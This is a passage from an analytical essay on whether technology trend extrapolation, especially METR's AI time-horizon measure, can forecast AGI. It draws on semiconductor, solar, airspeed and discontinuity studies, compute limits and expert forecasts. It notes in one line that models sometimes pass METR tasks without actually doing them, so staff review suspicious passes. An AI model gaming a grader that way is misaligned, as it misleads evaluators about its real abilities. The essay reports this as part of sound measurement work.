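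These figures make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including petrol, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled for fifteen was more likely to be dropped. Their results changed little when they left out various data, but that test does not correct for the technologies they had already dropped.

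### Experts against extrapolation

The usual alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts, who can think about causes. Jing Meng and colleagues compared the two methods for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They checked experts' past forecasts against actual costs in 2019, then did the same for forecasts they made with Moore's and Wright's laws from similar starting points. The ranges from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer. Even so, the experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than those from the two laws.

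Costs fell faster than nearly all the forecasts of both kinds predicted, probably because government policy and market changes sped up the whole energy sector. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the co-authors cautioned that the test covered one period and a set of correlated technologies. Because of that correlation, the six technologies amount to fewer than six separate tests.

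Experts also underestimated how quickly battery prices would fall. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. More generally, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviews of old expert forecasts find many of them inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

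Experts do better when asked about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each customer. The forecaster then looks up how fast costs have fallen for other technologies of that kind. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped actual costs by 83 to 100%.

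### The semiconductor roadmap

The chip industry offers the closest parallel to the dispute about AGI, because its engineers wrote down in advance which solutions they lacked. From 1992 they published forecasts of what chips would require over the next 15 years. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, set a target for the half-pitch of memory chips, half the distance from one wire to the next, to shrink from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 22 in 2016. Red cells in its tables marked the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, along with the dates by which they were due.

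The experts called the point where the red cells began the "Red Brick Wall". In 1999 they expected to reach it by 2005, at about 100 nanometres. In 2001 they thought it could come as early as 2003, because progress had sped up. They wrote that historical trends might end there without "real breakthroughs", and warned readers not to assume that every number in the tables would be achieved.

Chip features kept shrinking. The ITRS's 2003 edition projected 90 nanometres for 2004, past the supposed limit, and manufacturers reached 65, 45 and 32 nanometres over the following decade. By 2016 memory makers were working at about 20 nanometres, close to the target set fifteen years earlier.

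This is good evidence that a trend can continue past the last known solution, but engineers knew more about possible solutions than the red cells suggest. The 2001 roadmap discussed new insulating materials for the transistor's gate, projected for around 2005, and FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin, projected by about 2007. Intel brought them to market in 2007 and 2012. Both were late, yet chips shrank on time because engineers found other ways to make up the difference, such as straining the silicon so that current flows through it more easily. A red cell therefore meant that the industry was not yet confident in any candidate, though there usually was one. Engineers also had a table of what a solution had to achieve, to the nanometre, and nobody can draw up such a table for AGI.

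The same roadmap badly overestimated future clock speeds, the rates at which processors carry out basic steps. It projected a rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007 and 28.8 in 2016. Desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz, hardly faster than those of 2004.

Clock speeds had risen because of Dennard scaling, a regularity that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of *k*, its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) falls to 1/*k*, and it can switch *k* times as often. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls to 1/*k* × 1/*k*² × *k* = 1/*k*². The transistor's area also falls to 1/*k*², so a chip of the same size can hold *k*² times as many transistors and run *k* times as fast without giving off more heat.

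This works only while the voltage keeps falling. At low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, and each further cut makes the leak much worse. In the mid-2000s manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage in step with size. If the voltage stays fixed, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as before (1/*k* × 1 × *k* = 1), and *k*² times as many fit in the same area. With the usual *k* of about 1.4, the heat from that area doubles every generation. Processors were already hard to cool, so designers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. The 2001 roadmap assumed voltage would fall from 1.1 volts to 0.4 by 2016, but it fell much less.

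Transistor density and clock speed had both risen smoothly for decades, in the same industry and with the same customers. Engineers had several ways to make transistors smaller, but raising clock speed depended on one condition, falling voltage, much as the 25 projects depended on one material.

Programs that divide into parallel parts, including neural network training, kept getting faster, while programs that must run one step at a time sped up much more slowly. In the successor roadmap, IRDS (2022), the industry still expected devices to shrink aggressively for five more years, and the move to three-dimensional structures was going as the 2013 ITRS had predicted.

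### Solar power and airspeed

Expecting a trend to stop can be as serious a mistake as expecting it to continue. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares solar installations with successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual forecast. The agency repeatedly predicted that installations would level off at about the current rate, but they kept growing.

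According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), most models of the energy economy have underestimated how fast renewable power would spread and overestimated its cost. The forecasters had a mechanism, but their assumptions limited how much growth it could predict. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (2023) suggests that modellers relied on outdated data, left out the fall in cost that comes with production, and imposed maximum levels of deployment and minimum costs.

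Annual solar installations may now be levelling off. The world added a record 664 gigawatts in 2025, pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports, but growth in annual additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The industry body SolarPower Europe expects an 8% fall in 2026, which TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* (2026) describes as temporary. The research firm BloombergNEF is more pessimistic. Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025) reports that the firm blames policy changes in China and the United States for the slowdown and sees the industry "entering a low-growth phase".

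The long-run growth rate predicted the slowdown's outcome better than either the latest rate or an assumption that growth was over. At the end of 2023, a forecaster who expected no growth would have predicted 452 gigawatts for 2025. One who extended that year's 85% growth would have predicted about 1,550, which was further off. Growth had averaged roughly 23% a year over the decade to 2022, and extending that rate from 2023 gives about 680, very close to the actual figure.

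Airspeed is the standard example of a trend that stopped. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last updated 2020) covers the records from 1903 to 1976. The record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by a wide margin. It then rose by an average of 129 miles per hour each year until 1976, and has stayed at about 2,190 since. If it had kept rising by 129 a year, it would now be above 8,600.

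Astral Codex Ten explains the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached its limit at about the current record, and nobody had enough reason to pay for another. Physics was only part of the obstacle, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a larger aircraft in flight, flew at more than 4,500 miles per hour in 1967, though it was too specialised to count for the record. Airlines and air forces had little use for such speeds. A forecast made in 1970 from the curve alone would have missed this lack of demand, but asking who would buy the next aeroplane might have revealed it.

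### Jumps ahead of the trend

Trends can also fail because progress suddenly runs ahead of them. AI Impacts measured such jumps in years of ordinary progress. For example, if a record rises by two units a year until it reaches 600, and then reaches 800 five years later, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, explosives, ships and chess programs. Twenty trends jumped ahead at least once by ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 did so by a hundred or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps from 63 events, but many of the jumps were in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with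 a well-established trend.

An average trend had about 0.001 of these large, clear jumps a year, or roughly a 0.5% chance in any five years. The average covers long stretches of history when little changed, so the modern rate may be higher. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they regard their results as a loose upper bound on the rate elsewhere. Neither chess programs nor image recognition showed a jump of ten years' progress. In a companion page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says it is not convinced by any of the arguments that AGI will be an exception, though it calls the question open.

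How often a trend jumps depends a good deal on what it measures. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 4.6 jumps per trend for single features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for everything else. Someone who wants a larger ship can build one and accept the drawbacks. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. Overall performance is harder to improve suddenly because several things have to get better together.

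Some of the jumps were predictable from other trends. Early aeroplanes were improving faster than ships but could not cross the Atlantic. When their range became long enough in 1919, the record speed for a crossing rose about fourfold in one flight. Grace notes that anyone who followed the range and speed of rockets could have foreseen a similar jump for missiles in 1957. A forecaster who tracked only the fastest crossing would have missed both jumps.

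Limits based on a known mechanism can also be less reliable than they seem, as with solar power. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin. In 1987, researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin.

The study was designed to find unusually fast progress, so it does not measure how often progress stops. But its records include some very long pauses. After the Egyptians built the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

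### Which trends lasted

The table compares four of these trends by what further progress required.

| Trend | What further progress required | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Any of several changes in materials and design | Growing | Continued past the predicted wall |
| Processor clock speed | Falling voltage | Growing | Stopped in the mid-2000s |
| Cost of solar panels | Many savings in materials and factories | Growing, often with subsidies | Fell about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013 |
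| Airspeed record | New kinds of engine | Faded | No new record since 1976 |

The trends that lasted had several sources of improvement and customers who kept paying for it. Clock speed stalled when its only source of improvement ran out, though demand was still strong, and airspeed stalled when customers stopped paying for more. In 2001, clock speed looked as dependable as transistor density, so the smoothness of the curves would not have shown which trend would last. A forecaster had to know what was driving each one.

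The statistical tests show that simple extrapolation works reasonably well over five or ten years for technologies that people keep producing in growing quantities, and that it has done better than experts in those cases. The tests are a poor guide to how often production keeps growing. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data, which excludes anything that people abandoned early. They also used whatever records they could find, which favors successes because people keep better records of them. Even among the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond started with, one in five had not clearly improved, and the share among all technologies that once looked promising must be higher.

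Both databases also cover only the costs of things that people could already make. Past battery prices can help predict when batteries will become cheaper, but not when someone will build a new kind of machine. The databases cover only part of the chip industry's record, too. Farmer and Lafond's data include the cost of a transistor, which fell by almost 40% a year, but not clock speed.

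## What AI's own trend lines can and cannot show

AI has no decades-long price record, so forecasters extend trends in other measures. Near-term forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, which has grown fairly steadily since 2019. But the exact figures depend on METR's choice of tasks and curves, and those choices matter more as models improve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most tests have a maximum score, so they stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time people need for the same work. This measure has no maximum as long as somebody can supply longer tasks. The paper's 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security ranged from chores of a few seconds to problems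 that take an expert a full working day.

METR first times people on its tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years' experience, who get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

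METR then has the model attempt each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. Staff review suspicious passes because models sometimes pass without doing the task.

Models usually fail more often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer:

*p* = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

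Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* was about 12 hours and *β* was roughly 0.6. The curve gives it an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 70 minutes and a 30% chance on tasks of 48 hours. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore about a tenth of *h*.

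A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to solve about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary widely from one task to another. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third of them every time and never solved another third. METR measures task length by timing people who, like new hires, are unfamiliar with the project. They would be faster on a project they knew, so a two-hour task would take an experienced employee less time.

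### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) added 73 tasks to the task set, dropped 15, and measured the recent models again.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
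| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both task sets show growth speeding up, the new one more strongly. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. The 196-day figure in the last column is also partly based on old data, since METR did not retest models from before 2023.

METR's time-horizon scale may exaggerate the speed-up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's data to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the reasoning models of late 2024, models covered most of this easier range, so some of the fast growth in those years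 may reflect an easy part of the scale. This does not explain progress since 2025, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by then.

A forecast depends far more on the doubling time than on today's horizon. If the horizon starts at 12 hours, a doubling time of four months gives six doublings in two years, and 12 × 2⁶ = 768 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. A doubling time of seven months gives 12 × 2^(24/7), about 129 hours, or just over three weeks. The 89-day rate would give about 3,500 hours, or close to two years of work.

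An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon were 6 hours instead of 12, every later date would slip by one doubling time, or four to seven months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested both by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% change adds up, since a 12-hour horizon would grow in two years to about 1,220 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, but only 530 hours with one of 4.4 months.

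### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. By 2026 it was running out of them. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed completing only five of them, and METR estimated how long the others take. No task takes longer than 30 hours.

METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has a wide confidence interval. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's designers, cites a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. Using new tasks, METR raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to just over 12.

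METR's March 2026 estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's intervals for such models often extend a factor of two each way, so the true figure could easily be 6 hours or 24. A METR analysis that month tried other reasonable methods, and most of them lowered the result. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the task lengths lowered it by about a third, though that correction is very uncertain.

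In one check, the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than its real performance, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% success out to longer tasks. When there are few long tasks to pull the curve down, these failures can raise a model's estimated horizon.

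In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. So the chart that persuaded many people that AGI is near became least precise as its readings reached the lengths that matter most to the argument.

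The time horizon is also measured on test tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it far exceeds what models manage in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents, working unaided, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

### Has the curve already bent?

Many quantities grow exponentially at first, then level off at a ceiling, following an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Growth is fastest at the curve's inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

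The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 100 minutes. If that was half the ceiling, the ceiling was about three and a half hours. Seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR had published an estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, though its uncertainty interval included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling.

The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in minutes. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 20% adds 34² = 1,156 to the total, while missing a 5-minute horizon by half adds about 6, so the last few models largely determine the curve. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 20% miss the same weight at any length. The sigmoid's error in minutes was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not tried to minimize that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that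 the comparison is not like for like, and say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

There is a deeper difficulty with any sigmoid fitted before growth has clearly slowed. The curve is

*L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *c*))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *c* is the inflection date. Long before *c* this is almost exactly *L* × e^(*k*(*t* − *c*)), a plain exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection later by one doubling time leaves that early part unchanged. The early data therefore fit a ceiling of one day, one month or ten years equally well, and the forecaster who picks one has to justify it some other way.

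The paper's second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for the reasoning ability that developers added in 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first and levels off once the last sigmoid has passed its inflection point. The slope of the product's logarithm falls each time one of the sigmoids matures. Growth can speed up, as it did after 2024, only if a new factor is added to the product.

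Ge and colleagues say that extending METR's trend line means predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving. They leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely another advance as large as reasoning is. Their argument supports both the critic's claim that progress needs new ideas and the near-term forecaster's claim that a trend can include ideas nobody had named when it began.

The two-part model put the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026 and followed METR's line closely until about July. Since the base model was by then well past its own inflection, the horizon should have doubled only about once more. METR's scale had become unreliable two months earlier, so its chart is not a clean test of this prediction. The other evidence from late 2026, including the reports from METR and OpenAI, shows no sign of a plateau.

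*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from early 2026, found that steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and a saturating curve all fitted the results about equally well. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, treating the tasks like exam questions. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, a length that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

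| Growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating, quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Accelerating, power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A member of METR's staff replied that the data go back to 2019 and that only an exponential or a slightly faster curve would fit the whole period well. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four curve shapes still scored about the same. The older data contain a visible kink, which no single smooth curve fits well.

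The three curves that keep rising reach the one-month horizon within ten months of one another. For a forecast of two years or so, it matters much less whether growth is accelerating than whether it is about to stop, which the fits do not show. A critic who expects a plateau needs a reason for one, such as a limit on computing power or a skill that current training cannot teach. A near-term forecaster who relies on acceleration also needs a reason, because the data fit steady growth just as well, and steady and accelerating growth reach a 125-year horizon more than two years apart.

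### Other measures of the pace

Since METR's tasks are mostly programming, other measures are a useful check on the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures: METR's horizon, a general index of many tests, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It used hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues did for costs, to compare how well eight kinds of curve predicted the next six months.

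Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest, predicted all three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress had become.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change. Still, one would expect this pattern from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, so they are weak evidence about the pace of progress elsewhere.

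Pretraining loss is a more basic measure, but no company had published a long record of it until November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI (2026) reported its models' loss on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving famous open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

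Those small steps separate a fluent chatbot from a research mathematician. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level. He expected more to appear at about 0.68 to 0.7 but did not know which ones. So a forecaster can infer from a smooth line on this chart that models will improve, but not whether the improvement will include learning a new job. Pachocki also did not know how low the loss can go, because text is partly unpredictable.

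METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates from OpenAI's record that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further cut in loss takes a larger increase in computing power. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI's own contributions.

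The sevenfold figure is so large partly because the earlier period was slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Test scores still rose a great deal, mostly because of reasoning models. A forecaster who extrapolated pretraining loss alone would have predicted a stall, and one who thought in 2025 that pretraining was finished would have been wrong in 2026.

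The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test. He also reports a worry about tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, because OpenAI changed how it divides text after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so a better model can have the same loss per token. If the graph isn't corrected for this, it would hide progress between GPT-4 and its successors and look too flat before 2026. The change in tokens would not explain a fall in loss among recent models that all divide text in the same way.

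Google DeepMind's internal capability index, by contrast, had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have progressed at different speeds, but they also used different scales. Nobody has established how much capability one point on either represents, so the same progress can look steady on one and accelerating on the other. The two companies' accounts therefore don't necessarily conflict.

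### A scored forecast

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made forecasts based on their different views of trends. Christiano expected AI to improve continuously, with weaker systems coming before stronger ones, which would make past progress a good guide. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt advances and trusted extrapolation less. Each estimated the probability that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his estimate as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%.

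In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now be 67% in favour of Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have moved only to 52% for Christiano.

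The result is stronger evidence about the speed of progress than about whether it comes in jumps. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one point below that year's gold threshold, though they took up to three days on some problems. The last step to gold was therefore fairly smooth, but Christiano underestimated how soon it would come. He had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Neither gold-level system solved the sixth and hardest problem in 2025.

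Both forecasters thought gold unlikely, and it happened partly because of reasoning models, which nobody could have described well in 2021. But their probabilities differed by a factor of two, so this one result supports only a small update and can't settle their disagreement.

### Compute, money and power

All these trends come from a period when developers rapidly increased their spending. If the computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, and a dollar buys 40% more of it each year, spending has to grow almost threefold a year. At that rate, the cost of a leading training run would rise from $1 billion to about $190 billion after five years and $36 trillion after ten, about a third of what the world economy now produces in a year. Growth in computing power therefore has to slow, though nobody knows when.

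Epoch AI judged in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and the supply of advanced chips the tightest constraints. Companies were already discussing sites that would draw one to five gigawatts, as much as one to five large nuclear reactors produce. A run of that size would keep training compute growing at its historical pace until about the end of the decade, if someone spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the equipment.

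Companies increasingly borrow the money they spend on AI. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that stress in one part of this financing could easily spread. Airspeed records ended when customers stopped paying for faster aircraft, and lenders could similarly end the AI trend before physics or engineering does.

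There is also a limit to how much computing power developers can move from one use to another. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, estimates that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of developers' computing power, so they could increase the amount it used much faster than their total. If that share starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% after two years, and the computing power for reinforcement learning can then grow only as fast as the total. The forecast provides a cause for the speed-up and an estimate of when it should run out, which a curve fitted to the same data cannot do. OpenAI's record suggests that pretraining began improving quickly again at about the time this boost should have faded.

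By a rough calculation, slower growth in computing power could greatly reduce the horizon reached in two years. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months while training computation doubled about every six. If computation were the only cause and its growth rate halved, the horizon would double every fourteen months. Starting from 12 hours, it would reach about 39 hours in two years, instead of 129 at the seven-month rate. Better methods also contributed, but researchers need computing power to test new methods.

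Critics can argue more firmly from limits on inputs than from the lack of a named breakthrough, because people can estimate chip production, power supply and borrowing. But these limits probably leave room for several more years of growth, the years that near-term forecasts cover. The limits also mean that if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s and spending levels off, the chance of it arriving in any one year should fall.

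## Whether the trend lines lead to AGI

Even if money and electricity don't run short and AI's trend lines keep rising at their recent rates, the charts don't show how high a line must climb before AI can do most cognitive work. A forecaster who wants a date for AGI has to choose that level.

### Which height counts

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares decline to predict when superhuman AI will arrive for this reason, although they argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that such AI would be catastrophic. On the book's website, in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they grant that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But people want to know what AI will be able to do when the line reaches a given height. Anyone can project pretraining loss, for example, but nobody knows how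 well a model with a given loss will play chess until developers train it and find out.

Pachocki made the same concession about OpenAI's loss figures. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* lists the abilities that appeared as loss fell: coherent paragraphs with GPT-2, learning from examples in the prompt with GPT-3, useful step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, and recently major results in mathematics and cybersecurity. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which ability would appear at which point.

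This argument justifies a wider forecast but not a later one, because if nobody knows which height on the trend lines matters, it could be the next one.

The time horizon looks easier to translate because it is measured in human work, but forecasters who trust the same trend choose very different thresholds. In the reanalysis of METR's data, choosing a threshold of 125 years instead of one month moved the date almost four years later, even with the same steady growth. A threshold that high partly allows for test tasks being tidier than real ones.

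A horizon also applies only to one kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that a model does by looking at a screen, partly because models see poorly. If the weaker skill's horizon also doubles every four to seven months, it will take roughly two to four years to reach the stronger skill's current level. AGI has to cover most cognitive work, so its date depends on the skills that lag behind, for which there is much less data.

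METR's note describes another puzzle, which it does not explain. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, yet higher-priced jobs were no harder for the models. If length does not predict difficulty for some kinds of work, a time horizon for that work means very little.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposed a way to bridge this distance around the start of 2025. The forecaster picks a goal and the test closest to it, then extrapolates scores to estimate when models will reach the top of the test. Next, the forecaster lists what such a model would still lack and estimates how long each gap would take to close.

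Lifland forecast when AI would make progress in AI algorithms five times as fast as it would be without any post-2024 AI, a step towards AGI that may arrive before it. Lifland started with RE-Bench, a set of small research-engineering problems that human experts have also attempted, and gave models about a 50% chance of reaching the top of it by the end of 2025. The main gaps after that were longer tasks, tasks with poorer feedback, large codebases, and cost and speed. Lifland estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjusted for growth in computing power and for help from AI itself. Lifland concluded that the fivefold speedup was quite plausible by the end of 2028.

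The forecast depends on whether researchers can work on the gaps at the same time. Say a forecaster allows 12 months for longer tasks, 8 for poor feedback, 4 for large codebases and 4 for cost. The goal is 28 months away if each gap has to close before work on the next can start, but 12 months away if researchers can work on all of them at once.

Lifland also wanted to allow for gaps that nobody had listed. If there is a 40% chance that such a gap exists, and a 25% chance of closing it within five years, then the chance of reaching the goal in that time is at most 60% + 40% × 25% = 70%, even if the listed gaps are certain to be closed.

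A trend forecast still needs mechanisms, because someone has to estimate each gap. Task length and cost have their own trend lines, but poor feedback doesn't, so the forecaster needs a view on how a model could learn from work that nobody can grade quickly.

One critic replied that the estimates would be too low. Companies train hard on whatever people can measure, so those abilities improve quickly. The remaining gaps are in abilities that are hard to measure and probably improve more slowly, so recent progress on tests is the wrong basis for estimating them. The critic's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that outscored the critic on programming tests but could not do the critic's job unaided for even an hour. The critic could not say exactly what the model lacked, reasoning that if anyone could, somebody would have made a test for it.

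Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objected that RE-Bench contains no problems that call for a new paradigm. If AGI needs one, an AI that has mastered RE-Bench automates only the less important part of the research. Lifland answered that the method forecasts the overall pace of progress and does not assume that present methods are enough, but granted that it works less well if nearly all important progress comes from paradigm shifts. Lifland also granted that the data on how fast gaps close are too thin to rule out a sceptic's slow estimates. Even so, the method improves on both a trend line alone and an objection alone, because it makes the missing breakthrough one entry in a list, with a number that other people can dispute.

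### The same models at work

Companies now publish data on the gap between test tasks and real ones. In November OpenAI estimated how often its agents had completed tasks from its own researchers without help.

| Time the task takes a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

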